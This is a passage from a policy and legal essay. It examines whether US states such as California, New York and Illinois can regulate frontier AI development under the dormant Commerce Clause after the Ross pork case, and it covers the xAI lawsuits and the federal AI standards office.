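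*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign and voluntary rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest proposals failed while those resembling industry practice passed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Companies helped shape these laws, so their existing safety practices have probably influenced the states at least as much as the states have influenced those practices.

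Most other state AI laws have even less to do with training models. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay replying to Bullock's criticism of the Great American AI Act, points out that states mainly regulate chatbot operators and finished products such as automated decision tools. When a state law uses the word "developer", it usually means a company that builds such a product.

A case in Italy shows how a company can respond to a rule that covers only some of its users. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while people in the United States could still use it. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. It did not have to train a new model first.

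The other order, CSIS reports, was a federal export control directive issued on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. It restricted access to the models without requiring Anthropic to retrain them. It was also harder to apply than a rule about location, because a company can estimate where a user is from an internet address but needs some kind of document to check citizenship.

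Both cases suggest that a local rule need not change the model for everyone. They are weaker evidence about a California rule on pre-training, because neither government imposed a rule of that kind. OpenAI could also do without Italian users for a month more easily than it could lose Californian users permanently.

A duty to publish could still change a model indirectly. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small developer might move staff from routine safety problems to assessments of catastrophic harm. They add that a law that makes companies assess risks without weighing the benefits could discourage useful releases. Both effects are possible, though the main duties now apply only to companies with large revenues, and the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks. The cost is also small for them. If Illinois's yearly audit cost $10 million, that would be about 0.1 per cent of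 what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

Perault and Ramaswamy's objections are also in tension. They say the RAISE Act would impose paperwork without strengthening protection against harmful uses of AI. But they also warn that it could keep a model off the market if the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would make it more than paperwork. The amended act is much closer to the paperwork they describe, so it has much less power to change what people in other states can use.

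### Whose consent counts?

If a state did pass a rule that changed the model everywhere, a Texan who disliked it could not vote against the legislators responsible, and moving to Florida would not help, because the developer would offer the same model there. Frazier told the House subcommittee that about a fifth of Americans lived in Virginia at the founding, yet Virginia had no more authority over national matters than Delaware. In his view, California's large population and economy give it no right to govern Texans either.

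In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier suspects some legislators of wanting to change AI research and development elsewhere, and accuses them of a "savior complex". He quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor, who hoped to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world", and takes this as a tacit admission that the sponsor was trying to regulate beyond New York's borders. But any law that prevented a pandemic would protect people outside New York, whether or not its sponsor wanted to govern them.

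The lack of a vote is a real drawback, though it isn't unique to state laws. Texans also have no vote when a company in San Francisco decides what to put in its training data. Frazier could answer that a Texan who dislikes one company's model can use another's, whereas a law that binds every leading developer removes that alternative. This is a good objection to a rule that changes every model, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish, which leaves Texans with the same choice of models and more information about them.

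Emissions rules are a harder case for Frazier because they also spread without the consent of people in other states. He says AI is different because a bad law could deny Americans access to "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop". But that difference is about how much people could lose, and consent was missing in both cases. If the size of the possible loss sets AI apart, the harm an unregulated model could do must count too.

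Harm from unregulated AI development can also cross state borders. Suppose a developer in a state with no safety rules releases a model that helps someone create a pathogen, and people in Ohio die from it. They had no vote in the state that chose not to regulate, just as Texans have no vote in California. Frazier himself uses biological weapons to show why AI is a national concern, and the same example shows that one state's inaction can harm people in other states.

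A defender of Frazier's view can say that a state that does nothing forces no one to do anything. On this view, the person who made the pathogen is responsible for the deaths, and Congress, where both Texas and Ohio have representatives, is the right body to prevent them. This is a strong case for a federal law, but such a law can't protect people in Ohio until Congress passes it, and Frazier denies that states may act in the meantime.

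The reply from cross-border harm assumes that the state's law would make the disaster less likely. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that safety protocols and audits do this. A state law may also have no effect on a foreign developer that ignores it, or on a model that people have already downloaded. The case for a state acting on behalf of outsiders therefore depends on how much its law reduces the risk. SB 53 places little burden on people in other states and probably protects them only a little. SB 1047 would have required tests before release and banned the use of unreasonably risky models. It might have protected people in other states much more, but it would also have given California much more control over which models they could use.

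## Does the Constitution stop states from regulating AI development?

Frazier believes the Constitution already bars California from deciding how developers build models for the whole country. If so, a company that objects to SB 53 can sue now without waiting for Congress. Its most obvious argument would be the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce.

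The argument that a state law is unconstitutional because of its effects on other states is weaker than it used to be. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork that had large effects on farms in other states. A similar challenge to current state laws on frontier models would probably fail. A law that forced developers to retrain their models would be a closer case. No court appears to have decided either question.

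### Milk, beer and cantaloupes

The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states but doesn't specify what states may do when Congress hasn't legislated. Judges worked that out gradually. In Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a state's inspection, quarantine and health laws could considerably influence commerce elsewhere. He also saw force in the argument that the clause ruled out some state laws. By 1880 the Court had held that a state could not build up its own trade by burdening the trade of others. Lawyers usually divide the modern doctrine into discrimination, extraterritoriality and balancing.

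Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig (1935) shows what discrimination means. New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price for milk, then barred milk from other states unless farmers there had been paid at least that price. A Vermont farmer who could produce milk more cheaply therefore couldn't win customers in New York by charging less. The Court refused to enforce the ban because it protected a local industry from outside competition.

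In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer merchants affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. A brewer that wanted to run a sale in Massachusetts had to consider its Connecticut prices too. The Court said the law had the "practical effect" of controlling commerce outside the state. Many lawyers took this to be a separate rule against extraterritorial laws, which would apply even when a state treated in-state and out-of-state businesses alike.

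The balancing test comes from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona ordered a company that grew cantaloupes in the state to pack them there too, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant that the company didn't need. The Court struck down the order and held that a law that treats everyone alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

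The rule that lawyers found in Healy would be the most useful of the three to a company that objects to another state's AI law. Under that rule, a court could strike down a California law solely because of its effect on people in Texas, and the company would not have to prove favouritism or add up costs.

### What the pork producers lost

In November 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. Among other things, it bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Californians eat 13 per cent of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, according to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2022).

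Two farm groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued. According to the justices' opinions, excerpted in *Constitutional Law* (Barnett and Blackman, 2023), the groups estimated that producers would need $290 million to $348 million of extra capital to rebuild sow housing and make up for lost productivity. They also estimated that each pig would cost about $13 more to produce, an increase of 9.2 per cent at the farm, and that firms outside California would pay most of these costs at first.

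A district court dismissed the complaint before trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court affirmed in May 2023. When judges decide whether to dismiss a complaint, they assume its factual claims are true, so the producers lost without anyone disproving their figures.

The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farms alike. They relied first on Baldwin, Healy and a similar case about liquor prices, which they said created an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected this rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the laws in the older cases were protectionist, because they stopped outside firms from using their lower prices to compete. A general ban on extraterritorial effects would cast doubt on many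 ordinary laws, since nearly all state laws have some effect outside the state.

After Ross, a state law does not violate the dormant Commerce Clause just because it has effects in other states, such as Frazier's complaint that Texans would get a model shaped by California.

The justices disagreed about the producers' second argument, that Proposition 12 failed the Pike test. The official summary in the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) lists which justices joined each part of the opinion. Their votes depended on two questions.

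| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Did the producers describe a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back to the appeals court |

Six justices thought judges could do the weighing, and five thought the producers had described a substantial burden. The producers still lost five to four, because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

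Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought it impossible to compare farmers' dollars with voters' moral objections to cruelty. "Your guess is as good as ours," Gorsuch wrote. On the size of the burden, he pointed out that a producer could comply fully, keep its Californian supply separate, or stop selling in California, where other producers would replace it. He relied on Exxon v. Governor of Maryland (1978), in which the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in Maryland, even though every such producer came from outside the state. The Court reasoned that the dormant Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their ways of doing business.

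Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the pork complaint went much further than Exxon's. It alleged that farmers who did not want to sell in California would still have to follow its rules because the national pork market was so interconnected. Roberts agreed that an effect across state lines was not enough alone, but he thought that forcing compliance on producers who stayed out of the state's market could count as a substantial burden.

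Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that California was in effect regulating pig farming for the whole country, which is close to Frazier's objection about AI. Gorsuch answered the part about California's size by arguing that if a state's power to regulate sales shrank as its market grew, voters in small states would have more authority than voters in large ones. Only Thomas and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

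### What survives Ross

A state still may not discriminate against outside businesses, whether openly or through a law that looks neutral. Nor may it tie its own prices to prices elsewhere, as Connecticut did with beer. Courts also remain suspicious of state rules that interfere with trucks, trains and other means of interstate transport. Challengers can still invoke Pike against laws that treat in-state and outside businesses alike, although the majority called for "extreme caution" in using the dormant Commerce Clause.

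Other parts of the Constitution also limit a state's reach. The majority mentioned the Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires each state to respect the others' laws. Kavanaugh suggested that future challengers look at the Full Faith and Credit Clause and two others, one on import duties and one on the rights of citizens from other states. He took no position on whether those arguments would succeed.

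One appeals court has since used the older cases to strike down a state law. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a paper from the American Innovators Network, which advocates for small technology companies, describes the Eighth Circuit's 2025 ruling in Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison. Minnesota had tried to limit the prices at which drug manufacturers sold to wholesalers, and the court held that it could not because those sales took place outside the state. The court rejected Minnesota's argument that Ross had overturned the earlier cases against controlling prices in other states.

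The ruling could help an AI company, because developers often sell to other businesses before a model reaches the public. In Perault and Ramaswamy's example, a developer in Washington State sells access to a Texas firm, which serves customers in New York. If New York limited what the developer could charge the Texas firm, its law would closely resemble Minnesota's. But none of the frontier laws sets a price. The Eighth Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits.

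### Is a model different from a pig?

Pork looks like one of the divisible products that Frazier contrasts with AI training. A farmer can build larger pens for some sows and send their offspring's meat to California, but a developer can't train an eighth of a model under California's rules and the rest under other states' rules. If a court gave this difference enough weight, it could strike down a rule on training without contradicting Ross.

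But the producers in Ross argued that pork was hard to divide too. A processor sells cuts from one pig around the country, so the whole pig must meet California's standard if even one chop is sold there, though most of the meat may be sold elsewhere. The producers said farmers would therefore be "forced to comply" with Proposition 12. This is nearly the same as Frazier's argument about models, and the Court still refused to create a rule against extraterritorial effects.

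The costs are also close relative to what the businesses already spend. The producers expected costs per pig to rise by 9.2 per cent, and OpenAI's bill for research computing in 2024 would have risen by about 10 per cent if it had repeated every final run. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a production cost and the other is part of a research budget. In absolute terms, a second training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $490 million, which is more than the producers' highest estimate of the extra capital for their whole industry. Even so, these figures don't suggest that a second supply of pork is possible but a second model is not.

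Frazier has a better point about competition. Gorsuch's opinion assumed that if some farmers refused to change, others would supply California. The pork industry can also convert one farm at a time. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a rule on training data would bind all of them at once. If each trained a single model that complied with the rule, Texans could not buy an unaltered version from a rival. A developer could use this to show a larger burden under Pike than the farmers did.

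Perault and Ramaswamy's point about downstream use may help a challenger even more. Roberts was most concerned about producers who had to comply even though they did not want to sell in the regulated state. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position, because it can't stop someone from using the model in New York. If New York banned the release of such models, the developer would have to obey even if it had never sought customers there.

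In American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997), a federal district court accepted an argument from indivisibility and struck down a New York law on adult material online. Publishers had no practical way to tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so to obey the law they would have had to change what the whole country saw. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now locate users, verify their ages and turn features off state by state. It cites in support Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed.

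Paxton was a free-speech case, so its support is indirect. The essay is also more convincing about finished products than about models. A developer can block requests from Denver with a filter, but a filter can't remove data from a model it has already trained. A ban on some kind of pre-training data would therefore raise the problem in Pataki again, at least for a developer that could not reasonably afford a second training run.

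So the difference between pigs and models mainly affects how large the burden is, and only when a law requires a developer to change its model. A developer that only has to publish a document has no reason to train a second model, so it can't cite the cost of training one as a burden.

### Trying the three strands on SB 53

A hypothetical developer in Austin, Texas, has $1 billion in revenue and millions of users in California. It trained its model in Texas and made all its safety decisions there. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, issue a report with each new model, and tell California about serious incidents.

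The developer would have trouble showing discrimination. SB 53 applies to companies based on the computing power they used and their revenue, and a San Francisco company has the same duties as one in Austin. Several of the companies most affected work in California, including OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and xAI in Palo Alto. New York's milk law helped the state's farmers at the expense of outsiders, while much of SB 53's burden falls on California businesses. People at those businesses can lobby and vote against the legislators who wrote the law, which also helps protect companies outside the state.

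On extraterritoriality, the developer could argue that California would be making it disclose, and then follow, a framework for work its staff does in Austin. But this is milder than what happened in Ross, where a California law determined the size of pig pens in Indiana and North Carolina. SB 53 also doesn't control prices. The argument is even weaker for most covered companies, because much of their conduct takes place in California.

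A developer with no staff, customers or users in California would have a stronger objection to SB 53, which applies wherever a company trains its model. If California tried to fine the developer, it could argue under both the Due Process Clause and the Commerce Clause that the state lacked the power to regulate it. This problem is mostly theoretical, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue is very likely to have users in California.

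The remaining challenge is under Pike, which would first require the developer to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Its own paperwork probably wouldn't qualify. In Ross, four justices thought a 9.2 per cent rise in costs was not enough. The main developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so the added cost is likely to be a tiny fraction of their spending. Even the four dissenters wanted evidence of harm to the wider market, beyond the cost of complying.

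If a judge did reach the weighing stage, SB 53 would be easier to weigh than Proposition 12 in one respect, because it aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts compare with money fairly often. Barrett objected that nobody can weigh cruelty to pigs against dollars. A developer that proved a large burden might therefore persuade a justice with Barrett's view, and in Ross one more vote would have been enough to let the producers' case continue.

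A judge would lack the evidence to weigh SB 53's benefits against its costs. Suppose the law cost ten large developers $2 million a year each, or $20 million in all. It would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, the lowest amount in the law's definition, by two percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.02 points would be enough. Nobody yet knows whether publishing safety frameworks has either effect. Under Pike, the judge could also count only local benefits, and so would have to estimate how much of the harm would have fallen on Californians.

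This uncertainty favours California. A challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive, and a shrug about the benefits doesn't show that.

### New York is a harder case

The RAISE Act's duties are much like California's, but more of the conduct they govern happens out of state. None of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters in New York. Staff in California, Washington State or another country will have made most of the decisions that a company describes in its framework.

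The discrimination argument is slightly stronger if nearly all the companies that pay for New York's new office are from out of state. They could argue that the state is charging them to protect its own residents. Exxon makes that argument much harder, because the Maryland law in that case survived even though it fell entirely on out-of-state oil producers. The companies would need to show that New York was protecting a local rival, and it is hard to think of one.

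New York's law requires some connection with the state, since a large developer needs a current disclosure statement only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly there. A company that sells directly to New Yorkers plainly has that connection. In the example of the Texas firm that builds a legal assistant, the original developer may have no New York customers of its own. It could cite the Minnesota drug case and argue that New York is regulating a sale between companies in Washington State and Texas. New York could answer that it is regulating the operation of a model within its borders, not the terms of the sale.

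The outcome would probably depend on what New York demanded of such a developer. A statement listing its offices and owners is a small burden, even on a company that never sought business in New York. The first version of the act banned unreasonably risky releases. That ban would have been much more vulnerable to challenge, because it could have kept a model off the market everywhere. If the risk was real, though, New York could still have argued that the ban had a very large local benefit.

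Of the remaining duties, Illinois's yearly audit, which is probably the most expensive, would be the most likely target of a challenge. But a company can comply without changing its model, so a challenger would again have to argue mostly from its own compliance costs, which are small compared with the revenue of the companies that must pay them.

### Can another doctrine do the work?

In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a policy analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) accepts that Ross has made the dormant Commerce Clause an unreliable way to strike down laws like these. Frazier instead proposes a rule that states may burden interstate commerce but not obstruct it. A state would obstruct commerce if it shut people out of a national market, fragmented regulation of a subject that needs one national rule, or interfered with a federal programme.

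Frazier finds all three ideas in Buck v. Kuykendall, a 1925 case. Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that states could regulate highways for safety, but that the main purpose of Washington's law was "the prohibition of competition". The state was choosing who could use the road instead of regulating how people used it. It was also judging whether interstate services were adequate, which was a federal matter, and defeating the purpose of Congress, which had helped pay for the highway.

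Frazier considers the objection that Buck is itself a dormant Commerce Clause case, so a new name can't protect it from Ross. He answers that the Court in Ross questioned only whether judges can weigh moral preferences against economic costs, and left unchanged the older principles on access to markets and the need for uniform rules. He also draws on other clauses that the Court did not interpret in Ross.

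He is right that Ross did not overrule Buck. But Buck fits easily among the cases that Ross left standing, because it involved a highway and a law that shielded existing bus companies from a competitor. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished the older transport cases from Proposition 12 by writing, "Pigs are not trucks or trains." A developer would have to persuade a court that a frontier model is more like transport infrastructure than like an ordinary product such as pork. That argument has some force, since so many other businesses run on frontier models. Even so, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and doesn't stop anyone from using their models.

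Frazier's other two grounds are no easier to apply. Ross gives little support to the idea that judges should decide which subjects need a uniform rule. Gorsuch wrote that if the pork industry needed a uniform rule, the producers could ask Congress for one, although only Thomas and Barrett joined that passage. On federal programmes, Brandeis could point to an act of Congress that paid for highways, but Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposes state AI laws, but executive orders do not preempt state law on their own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out.

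The doctrine can also remove a state law without putting anything in its place, a drawback Frazier accepts. If Congress has no power to act, "the result is no rule at all". Congress does have power over frontier AI, but there would still be no rule until it used that power. Frazier describes the paper as a start that other scholars should test and refine, and a judge who wanted to adopt the doctrine would have to do much of that work.

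### Evidence, and who should weigh it

Others take Ross as a reason to bring courts better evidence. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that many state AI bills would impose costs outside the state that far outweigh their benefits within it, and that start-ups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to avoid those costs. This argument fits the Pike test. To win, a company would need to show how much a particular law costs, how much of that falls on interstate commerce, and why the law does so little for residents.

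According to the Harvard essay, it is doubtful that anyone can show this for the current laws, and challenges will likely depend on concrete evidence that a company can't comply or that the burden is excessive, rather than on general worries about innovation or a patchwork of state laws. The evidence may improve in a few years, as the states publish figures on incidents and auditors begin their work in Illinois. For now, a judge would have to rely largely on companies' forecasts of their own costs and on what legislators hope the laws will achieve.

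Gorsuch would keep judges out of such disputes even if the evidence were better, because he thought voters and their representatives should decide how much cost to accept for a given benefit. Six justices did not go that far, but his caution is easy to understand in a case about catastrophic risk. A judge who struck down a safety law because its benefits looked speculative would be making a forecast about AI that experts disagree on.

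Congress could decide that uniform rules for frontier models are worth having and preempt all state laws on them, even if those laws are cheap to follow, without proving anything to a court. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in a commentary published by WLF (2026) that opponents of state laws should turn to Congress for this reason. A lawsuit can deal with only one law at a time, may take years, and requires the challenger to prove that the law is unconstitutional. Jung wants federal oversight of AI, so he isn't looking for reasons to leave state laws in place.

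The case for leaving the matter to Congress is stronger because Congress has considered it. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* notes the irony that the dormant Commerce Clause might undo state laws that Congress had chosen to protect. Similarly, the pork producers in *Ross* had repeatedly failed to get a statute from Congress, and the majority saw no reason to give them the same result through the courts.

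### What companies and the Justice Department have argued in court

The executive order told the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws, and on 9 January 2026 the department set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its remit includes laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", are preempted by existing federal rules, or are otherwise unlawful. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the order named only Colorado's AI law, but other possible targets included SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

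The first large case challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, which imposed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech, was too vague, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by exempting systems that aim to increase diversity.

xAI also made the full commerce argument, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarises. It argued that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. It also argued that the law failed the Pike test because a developer might have to retrain its model for the whole country in return for speculative local benefits. xAI has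 no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

Ross is a direct obstacle to the first of these claims if the claim depends only on effects outside the state. xAI seems to have anticipated this, as Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that the company also relied on the "horizontal separation of powers", the general principle that one state may not govern another. The Pike claim is more promising, because a duty to prevent biased results might have required retraining. But Colorado could have replied that the duty applied to systems used in decisions on matters such as jobs, education and health care, and that xAI could adjust a product for those uses, or keep it out of them, without changing the underlying model.

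The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April but left out the commerce argument. Its complaint had two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause. The department argued that Colorado was pressing companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out statistical differences, and that the law's exemption for diversity allowed them to discriminate openly. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, and that the department's press statement did not mention the Task Force.

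The department may have had a procedural reason for this choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important, and the judge relied on that right when he let the department join. That reason has no bearing on how strong the commerce argument is. Still, the department had an early opportunity to make the argument and did not take it.

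Jung counts Colorado as the Task Force's first win, but the court did not decide that the law was unconstitutional. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the parties jointly requested a pause. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 28 days after Colorado finished writing its detailed rules to make that request. Colorado then replaced the law. By mid-November 2026 the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of the constitutional claims.

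xAI's case in Minnesota concerns a product feature. The state banned "nudification" technology, which creates realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as its only legal theory. On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the free-speech question, and xAI appealed the same day.

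The Justice Department filed a statement in that case too, and invoked the executive order. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department argued Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than federal law's, so the ban could cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also warned states against excessive measures that harm "national and economic security". The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, which struck down Minnesota's drug-price law, but xAI would have to raise a commerce claim before that precedent could help it.

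The closest thing to a challenge to a frontier law is xAI's December 2025 suit over AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by making it give up trade secrets and the First by compelling speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). When it asked for an injunction, xAI also argued that the law was too vague (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). The district court refused the injunction, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in late April 2026.

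The same free-speech argument could threaten SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. Manatt names it as a law that the Task Force might challenge on that ground, but considers the Task Force's theories "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". A victory on this ground would do little to support dividing AI regulation between Congress and the states, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well. So do the rules on taking property, vague laws and equal protection. If California can't make a developer describe its training data because that is compelled speech, Congress probably can't either. Of the main claims in these cases, only the commerce claim and the related claim about one state governing another would take power from the states and leave Congress free to use it.

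No one appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. Large developers may think the few documents these laws require are not worth a lawsuit, and most of RAISE does not apply until January. No court appears to have ruled on the commerce argument against any state AI law. The first ruling could come in Colorado if xAI returns to court once the state has finished its rules. But the law xAI would be challenging no longer has the duty of care, so it would be harder to argue that Colorado was making xAI retrain a model for everyone.

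## Why do critics of state laws want Congress to oversee development?

Courts will probably uphold the current state laws on frontier models, so critics who want those laws gone have to persuade Congress. Congress can preempt state law for almost any policy reason, and critics offer several. They say the federal government has classified intelligence and technical staff that the states lack, and that it has to compete with China and deal with other governments. They also say small companies can't keep up with many sets of rules. Most of these arguments rest on an economic theory about which level of government should do which job.

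### Who bears the effects of a rule?

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) summarises the theory that each job should go to the most local government that can do it and whose territory contains all the effects of its decisions. A town can set its library's opening hours because nearly everyone who gains or loses from them lives there. When a decision has large effects elsewhere, the people making it have little reason to consider those effects, so a higher level of government should do the job.

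Suppose a rule on testing new models would cost developers and their investors $600 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm, spread evenly over the population. The country would gain a net $200 million. California has about 12 per cent of the population, so its residents would get $96 million of the benefit. If they bore half the cost, because so many AI companies are there, they would pay $300 million. A California legislature that considered only its own residents would reject the rule, even though the country as a whole would gain from it.

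New York could make the opposite mistake. If the rule cost $600 million and prevented only $400 million of harm, the country would lose $200 million. But if New Yorkers received 6 per cent of the benefit and paid 3 per cent of the cost, they would gain $24 million and pay $18 million, so their legislature would pass it. Congress represents everyone who would benefit or pay, which is why the theory favours federal oversight here.

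Engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids fit this pattern well because their harm crosses state borders and each state has some reason to let another pay for inspectors.

Fu and Phillips-Robins add that because developers sell much the same model everywhere, a single rule saves companies money without depriving people of much local choice. Uses of AI such as mortgage decisions and self-driving cars vary more from place to place, and states have long experience of regulating them. The two writers consider development the strongest case for federal regulation, but in September 2025 they thought sweeping preemption unnecessary because the state rules that companies feared hadn't yet come into conflict.

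State legislators don't always focus as narrowly on their own state's interests as the theory assumes. California passed SB 53 although its own companies bear much of the burden, and the RAISE Act's sponsor hoped to protect the whole world. The theory also requires a government that can oversee development, and the federal government is less able to do this than supporters of federal oversight suggest.

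### Secrets, staff and tests

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told the House subcommittee that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. For example, to find out whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, testers must compare its answers with design details that only people with a security clearance may see. Intelligence about which groups are trying to obtain a pathogen would also help testers decide what to look for first.

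But none of the frontier laws requires a state official to do such a test, because the companies assess their own models. State laws also don't keep information from the federal government. California's attorney general and emergency office may send it incident reports, and must strongly consider national security when they do, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. Thierer's point would have applied much more strongly to the first version of New York's RAISE Act, under which the state would have had to show that a release created an unreasonable risk, perhaps without access to the best evidence.

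Thierer would put a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of frontier safety and give it more authority and money. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The government recently renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their systems, under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before release.

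Some of the secret work happens outside CAISSI, Thierer's preferred regulator. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Budd (2026). So CAISSI could not make full use of what these agencies know until Congress connected it to them.

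Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISSI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to recruit such people far more easily than states could. But CAISSI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing in under two and a half hours.

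Transformer estimates CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. IFP, a think tank, considers even that too little for the office's tasks. In the technical documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

State offices are weak in a different way.

| Office | Does it test models? | Can it demand information? |
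|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| California's emergency services office | No | Yes, the reports that SB 53 requires |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | No, but outside auditors will check compliance | Yes, as the duties take effect |

California has no systematic way to check whether companies have done what they promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement there to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's office will enforce some of the state's act itself. Illinois has gone furthest by requiring companies to hire experts, so the state needs fewer of its own.

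The federal government therefore has better testers than the states but less power to make a company answer. A developer can currently ignore CAISI's advice without breaking any law. Congress could give the office both money and legal authority, and it should if it wants federal expertise to have much influence.

### China and other governments

Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued in *1,000 AI Bills* that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American companies just as competition with China was intensifying. They are concerned that these rules could cause delays. If a Chinese developer were six months behind and a state rule delayed an American model by three months, the American lead would shrink by half.

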